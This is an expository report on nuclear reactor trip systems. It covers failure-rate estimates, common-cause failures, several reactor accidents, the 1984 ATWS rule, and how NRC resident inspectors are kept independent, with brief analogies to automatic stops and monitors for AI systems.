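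Technicians also tested the system about six times per reactor per year. Including those 3,262 tests lowers the estimate to about 1 in 10,000, but this figure still mostly reflects how few trips and tests there were. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 45,000 would take about 136,000 trips or realistic tests without a failure.

The researchers therefore built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would stop the system from working. They reviewed about 15,000 event records and identified 800 to 900 that were or might have been failures affecting safety. About half were clear, and the researchers gave the uncertain ones partial weight. They used these records to estimate how often each component fails, then combined the results.

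| Evidence for Westinghouse reactors | Estimated chance of a failure to trip, per demand |
|---|---|
| 1,845 unplanned trips | 1 in 3,700 |
| The same trips and 3,262 tests | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fault tree, automatic trip only | 1 in 45,000 |
| Fault tree, with operators able to trip by hand | 1 in 180,000 |

The automatic-only estimate has a 90 per cent range of roughly 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 18,000. The lower figure in the last row depends on the researchers' assumptions that operators would fail to trip the reactor 1 per cent of the time if the trip signals appeared in the control room, and half the time if most of the signals were missing.

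### How much depends on common causes

About 95 per cent of the automatic-only estimate comes from common-cause failures. Unrelated failures alone would make the system fail only about once in a million demands.

The largest contributor to the estimated chance of a failure to trip, at 46 per cent, is a shared cause disabling two circuit cards at once. The Westinghouse system has two parallel sets of logic, each with one card that sends the final signal to open a circuit breaker. Either card can shut down the reactor. The records contained two card failures in 7,424 demands, which gives a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000 for each card. If the cards failed independently, both would fail together about once in 9 million demands. Eide and colleagues put the chance that a shared cause would disable both at 1 in 100,000, about 90 times higher.

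Yet the calculation included no case of both cards failing together. Maintenance had disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, but the reactor was shut down and workers found the problem before restarting it, so the researchers left the event out of their main estimate. They based the shared failure rate largely on how often other components in Westinghouse protection systems had failed together. That is reasonable when data are lacking, but nearly half of the final figure depends on this analogy with other components.

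Common causes also account for most of the failure probability in other designs. For reactors made by Combustion Engineering, the NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives a failure probability of about 7 in a million without manual action, about 99 per cent of it from common causes. Across all manufacturers, normal wear and parts outside their specifications accounted for 80 per cent of common-cause events. Most of these events left equipment degraded but still working. Regular testing can catch this degradation before it disables several channels.

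The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. Eide and colleagues counted a trip as failed if at least 10 of 50 control rods did not go fully in. An earlier risk study had set the threshold at two rods, while another analysis found that one Westinghouse reactor would still shut down in most disturbances with 25 rods stuck.

Earlier estimates of the failure rate varied widely. A 1976 study found no failures in 110,000 trips, most of them on naval reactors, and estimated a rate of 3 in a million. A 1978 study excluded the naval record, included one failure at a German reactor, and estimated 1.1 in 10,000, almost 40 times higher. Trip breakers contributed less than 10 per cent to the failure rate in the 1984–1995 data, although several analysts had expected them to be the weakest part. Plants had improved the breakers in response to the 1983 failures at Salem.

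These estimates describe equipment from the 1980s and 1990s. Idaho National Laboratory's page *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, last reviewed in September 2024, still cites the 1984–1995 study. Newer digital equipment is harder to assess, which Liu, Ma and Lane attribute to limited operating experience, inconsistent classification of failures, and risk models that poorly represent the links between hardware and software.

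The nuclear estimates were possible only because engineers knew which parts had to work, had records of when those parts failed, and could count how many times each part had been needed. A comparable estimate for an AI monitor would require the same kinds of records.

### From failures per trip to failures per year

The danger to the public depends on how often the reactor needs to trip as well as on how reliably it does so. With a failure probability of 1 in 45,000, the 1983 rate of 6.5 trips a year would mean one failure about every 7,000 reactor-years, and today's rate of about one trip every two years would mean one about every 90,000. Both figures slightly overstate the danger, because failing to respond to a false alarm does no harm. Still, by reducing the need for trips, better feedwater pumps may have prevented as many failures to trip as improvements to the protection system.

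According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the Atomic Energy Commission set a much stricter objective for the consequences in 1973: a failure to trip should lead to serious harm outside the plant less than once in 10 million reactor-years. To meet that objective even at today's trip rate, manual action, backup equipment and the reactor's physical response would together have to prevent serious harm in about 99 of every 100 failures.

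### What the records leave out

As trips become rarer, researchers have less evidence of how protection systems perform in real disturbances. At about one trip per reactor every two years, a fleet the size of the one Eide and colleagues studied would need around 80 years to produce another 1,845 trips. Tests already supply most of the evidence. In the Combustion Engineering study, real trips revealed only two component failures, while testing and routine plant tours revealed most of the others.

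Routine testing and calibration at Westinghouse plants do not show how a sensor would behave in the heat and steam of a real accident. In the regular channel test, technicians feed in an artificial signal that bypasses the sensor. They calibrate the sensors separately, about every 18 months.

The NRC also tracks accident precursors, a broader measure that includes failures of equipment other than the protection system. It defines a precursor as an event or fault that raises the chance of damage to the reactor core to at least 1 in a million. King reports that the yearly number has fallen by about 60 per cent over 25 years, but most of the improvement may be in the milder cases. In a separate analysis of a recent decade, the NRC found a decline in precursors overall but no statistically significant trend among those with a probability of core damage of at least 1 in 10,000. These serious precursors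 are so rare that a real improvement could easily go undetected. Trips also don't explain all of the overall decline. When voting on the inspection changes, one NRC commissioner attributed the fleet's lower risk partly to equipment that plants added after Fukushima.

None of these measures covers conditions that nobody anticipated. The Westinghouse fault tree included two trip signals, chosen because they would detect accidental withdrawal of control rods, and a further calculation added a third. The model would omit any accident that designers had never imagined. If such an accident left every monitored quantity within its normal range, the protection system would not trip the reactor, and the records would not count this as a failure to trip because no reading had passed a setpoint.

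## Accident investigations: what automatic trips did and did not prevent

Trip statistics show how often protection systems act, but little about how they come to fail or what happens at a plant after a trip. Investigators have described both in detail for a few events. At Browns Ferry in 1980 and Salem in 1983, reactors failed to trip properly. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the reactors tripped as designed, but their fuel still melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, the trip helped destroy the reactor.

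### Browns Ferry 3: no room for the water

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, were shutting it down to work on the feedwater system. They reduced power to about 35 per cent and then tripped the reactor by hand, the normal next step. The rods on the west side of the core went in, but on the east side 76 of the reactor's 185 rods stopped partway. The NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) records that a second trip left 59 rods partly withdrawn and a third left 47. The fourth put them all in, about 15 minutes after the first. Cooling stayed normal throughout, and the fuel was not damaged.

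The electrical side of the protection system had worked, and operators saw the valves on the east side open. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, traced the problem to the plumbing. As the rods rise, they push water into two sets of discharge pipes, each serving about half the rods. The pipes have to be nearly empty beforehand, and sensors in a tank at the end are supposed to send a trip signal if water collects there. At Browns Ferry, the east pipes were almost full, but the sensors had not sent a trip signal.

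The tank stood on the west side of the building. The drain from the west pipes was about 15 feet long, but the drain from the east pipes was about 150 feet long, only two inches wide and nearly level. Water could leak into the east pipes faster than it drained into the tank, which emptied through its own short drain. The east pipes could therefore fill, even with nothing blocking the drains, while all four trip sensors worked correctly and registered a nearly empty tank.

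Lanik used timings to estimate how much water was in the pipes. After earlier trips, the tank had taken 42 to 54 seconds to fill to the trip level, but this time it took 19, which suggested that the pipes already held water. Before the second attempt, the pipes drained for 93 seconds at the measured rate of 11.6 gallons a minute, enough to free about 18 gallons of space. The rods moved about as far as expected from tests for that much space. By the same reasoning, the pipes had roughly 40 gallons of free space at the first attempt, when they should have had about 300.

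Nobody established why the water was there. The most likely explanation was a blocked drain or vent, but the first trip or the inspections that followed may have cleared the blockage. The NRC spent about 300 inspector-hours on an inspection the following week and found no breach of requirements in the areas it covered. Based on the available record, the main fault was in the design.

Within five days, the NRC told every operating plant with a General Electric boiling water reactor to check its pipes for water and then run two test trips. It also required procedures for a failed trip, which Browns Ferry's emergency instructions had lacked. Further analysis found another way the pipes could fill. Compressed air holds the discharge valves shut, and if its pressure fell, the valves could drift slightly open. Lanik calculated that 185 drives leaking 2 gallons a minute each would send 370 gallons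 a minute into the pipes, enough to fill all 600 gallons of space in under two minutes, possibly without moving the rods. Losing air pressure was not rare, and in January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to add an automatic trip on low air pressure. The permanent modifications, due by the end of 1983, connected the pipes and tank so that water could not fill one without the sensors in the other detecting it in time.

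### Salem 1: two breakers with the same fault

At Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, the fault was in the two circuit breakers. Opening either one releases the control rods and trips the reactor. On 25 February 1983, the protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand within about half a minute. The next day, after questions from NRC staff, the company re-examined a computer printout and found that both breakers had also failed on 22 February. The company had restarted the reactor after that first failure without knowing that the automatic trip did not work.

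The first failure of the automatic system went unnoticed because of a coincidence. An electrical fault had set off many alarms, and the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic signal arrived. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before using it, but the manual trip then shut down the reactor.

On 25 February, operators took about 30 minutes to recognise the failure, though they had shut down the reactor long before then. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), they neither understood nor trusted the indicators that showed a trip signal. They had some reason for doubt, since later tests showed that a very brief signal could light the alarm panel without lasting long enough to trip the reactor. The delay did no harm, and both failures happened at low power. Even in the most demanding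 case the NRC considered, a complete loss of feedwater, operators would have had about a minute and a half to stop the turbine and keep the pressure within design limits.

In each breaker, a small spring-loaded latch was supposed to release when the trip signal cut its voltage. This design is fail-safe if the power goes off, but friction can still keep the latch from releasing. The latches were worn, dirty and badly lubricated. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. Workers cleaned and lubricated the latches in January 1983, but they did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations, and the quality assurance department did not review the job because the paperwork classified it as unrelated to safety. The NRC suspected that several causes had combined, and considered wear from frequent use the most probable. The second breaker offered little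 protection because it had the same kind of latch and had been neglected in the same way.

Salem had warnings before these failures. At its other reactor, one breaker failed in a test in August 1982, and a breaker also failed during a real trip in January 1983, when the second breaker opened and shut down the reactor. NRC's *Issue 75* lists two bulletins and a circular on closely related problems, issued to plants between 1977 and 1981. Routine tests did not expose the danger. Both breakers had worked on 20 February, two days before they failed, but a single successful test is weak evidence about a latch that sticks only some of the time.

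The NRC therefore required new latch devices to work 25 times in a row at the manufacturer and another ten times after installation. A single failure was enough to reject a device. Technicians also had to measure the force needed to open each breaker, which could reveal deterioration before the breaker failed. One breaker at Salem had needed 38 ounces, above Westinghouse's limit of 31 for a new breaker.

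The manual trip had worked because the hand switch also powered a separate coil that opened the breaker by a different mechanism. The automatic signal was not connected to that coil, and the NRC made plants with Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors connect the two. It also required every plant to have a programme for analysing unplanned shutdowns before restarting. Such an analysis might have revealed the failure of 22 February in time to prevent the next one.

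### The 1984 rule

Engineers call a disturbance followed by a failure to trip an "anticipated transient without scram", or ATWS. The NRC was already considering ATWS rules when the Salem breakers failed. It had published three proposals in 1981, and 19 of the 40 comments it received favoured no new rule, in some cases because the commenters thought the risk was already low enough.

The final rule appeared in the Federal Register in June 1984. The accompanying explanation cited Salem, Browns Ferry and an earlier failure at Kahl in Germany as common-cause failures that had happened despite designs meant to be highly reliable. It noted that existing trip systems used varied sensors but generally had identical logic circuits and breakers. The rule consequently concentrated on adding different equipment after the sensors:

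| Reactor type | Backup equipment required |
|---|---|
| All pressurised water reactors | Separate equipment to start backup feedwater and stop the turbine |
| Pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | The same, plus a second system for cutting power to the rods |
| Boiling water reactors | A second system for driving in the rods, pumps to inject boron, and an automatic shutdown of the recirculation pumps |

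Boron absorbs neutrons, so injecting it can stop the chain reaction even if the rods are stuck. Shutting down the recirculation pumps slows the flow of water through the core, so more of the water turns to steam. In American boiling water reactors, this weakens the chain reaction and cuts power from 100 to about 30 per cent within roughly a minute, which gives operators time to take other measures.

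The rule did not require Westinghouse plants such as Salem to have a second, independent automatic system for inserting the rods. The NRC judged the benefit to be slightly greater than the cost and said it would propose the requirement separately. The text in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, still does not include it. Westinghouse plants must be able to withstand a failure to trip, and their breakers have the extra coil.

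How well new equipment addressed the problem at Salem is debatable. In a June 1983 meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how a second trip system addressed a failure that investigators had blamed on poor maintenance and management. A company that neglects one system may also neglect the other. Still, the manual trip worked at Salem despite the neglect because it used a different mechanism. Diverse trip mechanisms can compensate for some bad maintenance, but relying on them for that would be rash.

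Cost also limited the rule. Starting the boron pumps automatically and increasing their capacity would have reduced the risk at existing boiling water reactors by a factor of about seven. This would have cost an estimated $24 million per plant, partly because a false signal would put boron into the reactor and keep it shut down for cleaning. The NRC required automatic injection only for new plants and those already built with it. One commissioner objected because he wanted it at all boiling water reactors.

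### Three Mile Island 2: a successful trip, then lost cooling

The accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The main feedwater pumps stopped, the turbine shut down and pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam. About eight seconds after the accident began, the reactor tripped, and the control rods went in and stopped the chain reaction.

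The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received an electrical command to close, but operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water kept escaping through the open valve.

Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and began to replace the lost water. A few minutes into the accident, operators cut the flow back sharply. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the cushion of steam in that tank keeps the pressure steady. Steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank, so its level rose even though the reactor had too little water. No instrument showed the water level over the fuel, and the operators took the rising level in the tank to mean that the reactor had too much. Someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak more than two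 hours into the accident. About half the core eventually melted.

In *Three Mile Island*, Walker (2004) attributes the crisis to "mistakes, oversights, and misjudgments" and calls it the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten its neighbours' health. Once the cooling water was gone, decay heat was enough to melt the fuel. President Carter's commission found that the accident would have been relatively minor if operators had left the emergency pumps running. It also faulted the operators' training, the procedures and the control room. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, a similar valve had stuck and operators had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power and escaped damage, but nobody had passed an adequate warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

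After the accident at Three Mile Island, plants installed more reliable indicators of valve position and retrained their operators, and the NRC expanded its resident inspector programme. The NRC also changed the order in which the relief valve and the trip responded to rising pressure. At Three Mile Island, the valve was set to open at a lower pressure than the one that tripped the reactor, so it opened first. The NRC had plants of this design reverse the order, so a trip can often keep the pressure from reaching the valve's setting.

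### Fukushima Daiichi: the same outcome without the operators' mistake

When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running. Sensors detected the shaking and tripped all three. The earthquake also cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed.

About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. It disabled the generators serving the three reactors and much of the electrical switchgear, and two of the reactors also lost most of their battery power. The plant had several generators in case one broke down, but many were in basements that the same wave could flood. The company had protected the plant against a tsunami of about 6 metres. Its calculations in 2008 had suggested that one of more than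 15 metres was possible, but it had not strengthened the defences in response.

Unit 1 had a cooling system that could work without pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes in a tank of water, condensed and flowed back by gravity. Operators had been switching the system on and off to avoid cooling the reactor too quickly, and it happened to be off when the tsunami arrived. The loss of control power then sent a signal to close the system's valves. Designers had chosen that response to stop a broken pipe from leaking, but it was disastrous for a reactor that had no other cooling. Staff were unsure for hours whether the system was working. The fuel in Unit 1 began to melt that evening. Steam-driven pumps cooled Unit 2 for about three days and Unit 3 for about a day and a half before their fuel melted too.

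The meaning of "fail-safe" depends on the hazard. The safe direction for control rods is always inward, but the safe position for a cooling valve may be open or closed, depending on the accident.

Few of the reforms concerned the trip, which had worked. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012 and tightened its requirements for floods and power failures. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies in which installed equipment fails. These measures let a plant keep its fuel cool for longer after a trip.

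### Chernobyl: a trip that at first added reactivity

Soviet experts presented the first detailed account of the Chernobyl accident in August 1986 and put most of the blame on operators who had broken rules. An international advisory group largely accepted this account. After two later Soviet commissions produced new evidence, the group revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. INSAG-7 gives far more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to share what was known about it.

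Chernobyl's RBMK reactors used water for cooling and graphite to slow neutrons, because slower neutrons are more likely to cause fission. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it turned to steam it absorbed fewer, while the graphite kept slowing them, so under some conditions boiling raised the reactor's power, which caused more boiling. In American boiling water reactors, boiling lowers the power.

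On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen well below the planned level, and operators had withdrawn most of the control rods to keep it running. They had also blocked several protective signals, including one that would have tripped the reactor when the turbine stopped. The 1986 account treated these as grave violations. Later investigations found that the rules allowed operators to block at least the turbine signal, and that blocking the signals was not the root cause of the disaster.

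The more serious problem was with the rods. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the trip at first strengthened the chain reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in, compared with two to four in an American boiling water reactor. The core was 7 metres high, so at the rods' average speed the graphite would take about three seconds to cross the 1.25 metres.

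A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, records that an operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40. Signals of a rapid power increase came three seconds later. According to the operating log, severe shocks occurred at 01:24 and rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

Specialists have disagreed about whether the trip started the runaway or made an existing one worse, but on either view it made the reactor more dangerous when it was needed. According to INSAG-7, the slowing pumps reduced the flow of water, steam built up and the resulting rise in reactivity was at least partly responsible for the runaway. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, disputed this in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that the flow had fallen by only 10 per cent in 36 seconds, that the automatic controls had coped and that power had not risen during that time.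 Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to blame the design, but his argument rests on recorded data that others could check.

Operators had little way of knowing this. At low power they had no working detectors inside the core, and the detectors outside it could not show how power was distributed from top to bottom. The danger depended on how many rods were still partly inserted, but the system that calculated this number took 10 to 15 minutes, and its instruments were about 50 metres from the control desk. Tests at another RBMK plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the rods could raise reactivity. The designers knew of the result, but they had not corrected the fault or made operators understand its importance.

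After the accident, engineers removed the column of water beneath the graphite and made the rods insert faster. They also added fixed absorbers to the core and required operators to keep more rods partly inserted. These changes reduced both the flaw in the trip and the effect of steam on power.

### What can five accidents support?

In all three cases where the core was destroyed, the trip mechanism had received its signal. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima it also worked as designed, but the cooling failed afterwards. Any proposal for an automatic stop therefore has to cover the period after the stop. For an AI system, that would include the tasks that people or equipment had been relying on it to do.

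The two American failures to trip did no damage. Both reactors were well below full power, and operators had time to try again or use another mechanism. A failure to trip during a severe disturbance at full power might have been much worse.

It is also hard to draw a simple lesson about human intervention. Operators rescued the reactor at Salem, but at Three Mile Island they shut off most of the water that would have saved the core. Preventing people from overriding automatic equipment might have helped at Three Mile Island, but relying entirely on the automatic trip would have made the Salem accident worse. The stronger lesson is that operators need instruments that measure what matters. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve instead of its position, and the sensors at Browns Ferry measured the wrong part of the plumbing. As a result, operators made poor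 decisions or had no reason to make any.

These five cases do not show how common these outcomes are, because they are famous for what went wrong and leave out the thousands of trips after which a plant cooled down normally. Worn parts and confusing displays may also have been present at many plants that never had an accident, so finding them at Salem does not show how much they raise the risk. The causes are also partly uncertain. Nobody explained the water at Browns Ferry, and the experts changed their account of Chernobyl after six years.

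A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. Salem showed that two redundant, regularly tested breakers can fail together, and Fukushima showed that a reactor core can melt even after the reactor trips as designed. But deciding how much to spend on better trips, backup cooling or operator training requires failure rates from ordinary operation.

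## Programme documents: what resident inspectors do and how they are kept independent

The trip breakers at Salem stuck because the plant had neglected their latches for years. Control room readings could not have shown this, but someone who watched the maintenance and knew the manufacturer's instructions might have noticed. Resident inspectors are at the plant partly to find such problems. They need enough access and time to see them, and enough independence to report them after years of working beside the people responsible.

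### From the regional office to the plant

Before the programme began, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices. An operating reactor typically had about two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) estimates that these inspectors spent about a quarter of their working hours on inspection. On site, they watched work for about a fifth of the time and read documents for the rest, so the NRC knew each plant largely through the licensee's own records.

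In mid-1974, the Atomic Energy Commission began a trial at two locations, basing an inspector near a cluster of reactors instead of at a regional office. By the time the trial ended in late 1976, inspectors were spending more time on site and knew the plants better. Evaluators found no clear evidence that the inspectors had lost objectivity, but the trial was too small to show much about that.

The NRC then compared four arrangements: keeping the cluster system, putting at least one full-time inspector at every site, inspecting operating plants around the clock, or combining round-the-clock inspection with constant monitoring of the control room. It chose the second, which would more than double the time inspectors spent on site for about 30 per cent more money. Round-the-clock coverage would have cost much more without making the inspectors correspondingly more useful. The NRC recognised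 that its choice also carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because one inspector would usually work alone among the licensee's staff.

President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, and the Commission approved the plan that June. Funding arrived in July 1978. Moving people at short notice was difficult, and only 8 of the planned 22 inspectors were in place by the end of September. A year later there were 40, against a target of 49.

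By then the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the plan. In July 1979, the Commission decided to put at least two residents at most operating sites, and the target for September 1980 rose from 76 inspectors to 157. The added inspectors were to focus on observing work and checking equipment directly. According to the NRC's *Task I.B.2*, staffing reached 94 per cent of its target by December 1980, about as high as the agency expected to sustain with normal turnover. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) reports that every operating site had a resident by 1981.

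Greher and colleagues also considered a second inspector on site the best protection against lost objectivity. A House committee had warned that daily contact with the licensee naturally led to some loss of objectivity, and had doubted that one person could know enough to oversee a whole plant. For technical breadth, the NRC relied on specialists who would keep visiting from the regional offices.

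Licensees welcomed the residents, who could clarify rules and discuss technical problems on the spot. But the licensees were unwilling to say that residents made the plants safer.

### A working day

A resident inspector reads the control room's logs, watches repairs, walks through parts of the plant to look at the equipment, and talks to the people working on it. Some inspections take place at night or at weekends.

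After Three Mile Island, the NRC had inspectors check that valves and switches were in the right positions for standby equipment to work. Inspectors also followed tests from instrument calibration to the equipment's return to service, and watched routine maintenance for mistakes such as using the wrong lubricant. They searched instrument racks for unauthorised jumpers, which are temporary wires that bypass part of a circuit. A forgotten jumper could disable a protection channel even though the sensor still worked.

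Much of the remaining work involves the licensee's corrective-action programme, the system a plant uses to record its own faults and track their repair. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure that covers these programmes, more than under any other procedure, according to King.

Plant workers can also bring safety concerns, which the NRC calls allegations, directly to a resident. This gives the agency information that may never have reached the licensee's records. The residents' assessments go into public quarterly reports, as the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* describes.

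Between October 1978 and June 1979, resident inspectors spent about 95 per cent of their working hours at the plant but only 53 per cent on inspection. Writing up inspections took another 16 per cent, and requests from other NRC offices and calls with supervisors took up much of the rest. A plant runs for 168 hours a week, so even two residents see only a small sample of what happens there.

### What residents may see and order

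The Code of Federal Regulations requires licensees to give resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, once the inspectors have met the security and radiation-safety rules. Plant staff must not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Even in the programme's first years, residents walked around without an escort, found documents themselves and went directly to the people they wanted to question.

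Their power to give orders is much narrower, and they have no authority to direct the operators to trip the reactor. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, revised in March 2025, managers oversee how the agency rates findings and what enforcement follows. Inspectors must brief their supervisors before presenting conclusions to the licensee, and managers check that inspectors keep to the agency's positions instead of offering their own interpretations of the rules.

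A resident can still prompt a shutdown through the plant's licence conditions, which list the equipment that must work and how long the reactor may run without it. The limit for one emergency diesel generator, for example, is often 72 hours. If an inspector shows that a generator would not start when needed, the licensee has to treat it as out of service and the time limit applies. If the generator is not repaired within the limit, the licensee must shut down the reactor without waiting for an order from the NRC.

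Senior NRC officials issue formal shutdown orders, which can take effect immediately if public safety requires it. In March 1987, the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

### From a concern to a rating

Most concerns lead to something much milder. Since 2000, the NRC has assessed plants under its Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a system that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. An inspector with a concern briefs a supervisor, and they consider whether the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have met. If so, they decide whether the failure is "more than minor". Minor failures generally stay out of inspection reports, although the licensee must still correct any violation. The rest become findings, and the NRC gives each a colour. Where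 it can calculate the effect on risk, it uses these thresholds:

| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Other criteria apply to subjects such as emergency planning, where a core-damage calculation would be little help. The same colours apply to performance indicators. For example, a plant with more than three trips per 7,000 critical hours gets a White.

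The great majority of findings are Green. For these, the licensee fixes the problem, and inspectors may check the repair later. A White finding leads to extra inspection. Several findings, or a more serious one, lead to larger inspections and the attention of more senior officials. In the most serious cases, the NRC considers whether the plant should keep running. Wilful violations and those the licensee fails to correct can lead to stronger enforcement, even if they began as minor.

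The colours measure risk, not how badly the licensee behaved. Since 2015, inspectors have averaged about 70 per cent fewer findings worse than Green per year than in 2000–2014. King attributes much of the fall to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. An act of neglect rated White in 2005 might therefore be rated only Green today.

Whether a resident's concern goes any further also depends heavily on the supervisor's judgement. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings. It did not substantiate the complaint, and it found cases in which the supervisor had first disagreed with an inspector and later accepted the inspector's position. One of the disputed issues had gone to the licensee only as an "observation", and the licensee had not resolved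 it when the investigation ended. The investigators saw no safety concern in it.

### Guarding against closeness to the plant

The best-known safeguard is a limit on how long a resident may stay at one plant. The limit was seven years from 1997 until September 2025 and is now ten. The NRC's 2022 description of the programme gives the earlier figure.

The seven-year limit had already become less firm in 2024, when the NRC issued guidance that allowed exceptions while another of its documents still set a strict maximum. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that this inconsistency could undermine confidence in the agency's integrity and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by removing the strict version and keeping the one with exceptions. In September 2025, the Commission raised the general limit to ten years because the agency was struggling to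 fill resident posts. The exceptions remain. In June 2026, the NRC also applied the ten-year limit to residents at fuel facilities (NRC, 2026).

Inspectors live near the plants they oversee, and Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. A longer stay also lets an inspector learn more about the plant. NRC staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, so the new policy relies more on those safeguards.

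As of December 2022, the NRC's measures to keep resident inspectors independent included discouraging them from joining social activities that involved plant employees and requiring them to disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. The NRC (2025) revised its chapter on employee conduct in March 2025 and deleted requirements it considered duplicative or unnecessary, so these details may have changed.

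Supervision from the regional office is more demanding. Under the NRC's objectivity rules, a supervisor should talk with the residents at each site several times a week. Managers must watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. Every resident must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, which gives them a chance to notice practices that have come to seem normal at their home plant. The NRC (2026) listed this version of the rules as current in late August.

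The rules define objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards the licensee. Managers who visit a plant therefore ask its executives about their dealings with inspectors, including any conflicts over findings. This can expose an inspector who is hostile or careless with facts. It could also make residents reluctant to press an unpopular point, because they know the company will be talking to their manager. The rules reduce that danger by requiring managers to check whether a licensee's complaint is valid before acting on it.

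Outside inspectors provide another check, because they have no daily relationship with the plant's staff and may question something that the residents have accepted. In the programme's early years, the NRC also had a national team that inspected licensees' management and was supposed to evaluate the objectivity of NRC inspectors, but by early 1980 the team had not tried to assess objectivity directly. Today, this outside view comes mostly from regional specialists and teams, whose hours the NRC has cut.

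### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

Every operating plant receives a baseline inspection, however well it performs. Before the recent changes, resident and visiting inspectors together spent about 2,012 hours a year on it at a typical site with two pressurised water reactors, roughly one person's full working year. These hours cover direct inspection but not preparation or report writing.

In March 2026, the Commission approved changes that the NRC expects to reduce baseline hours by 38 per cent. The figure also includes savings made in 2025 and cuts to security inspections that were still only proposals, as the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains. King gave this breakdown in the staff proposal, with a starting total slightly above 2,012:

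| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Corrective action, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Herrera described two changes the Commission made to the proposal. The staff had wanted to abolish the regular team inspection of corrective-action programmes, but the Commission kept a smaller version every three years. The staff had also proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, which the Commission changed to every three years. Engineering inspections had averaged 280 hours a year and would now average about 58, a cut of nearly 80 per cent.

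The NRC (2026) announced that each operating plant will still have at least two resident inspectors. Their baseline work will fall by 232 hours a year, so most of the overall reduction will affect visiting inspectors. Residents will take over some of the visitors' work and act as a reserve for extra inspections.

The NRC justifies the cut partly by the long decline in trips and accident precursors. Required inspection hours had fallen by only 7 per cent since 2000, and some procedures rarely produced findings. The agency was also responding to political direction to make oversight more efficient, under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees, under the executive order of May 2025.

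Trips and precursors are better evidence here than the number of findings, which tends to fall when inspectors look less. But King concedes that nobody can calculate from these trends how many hours of inspection a safe plant needs. Good performance may mean that the old level of inspection was excessive, or that it was helping to keep standards up. His list of drawbacks includes missing hidden design problems and taking longer to notice early signs of declining safety.

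In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell voted for the changes but called the comparison with 2000 somewhat misleading, because baseline hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The proposed total is about half that peak. Crowell also wanted engineering inspections to remain annual until the NRC had reviewed the effects of the new programme, but lost on that point.

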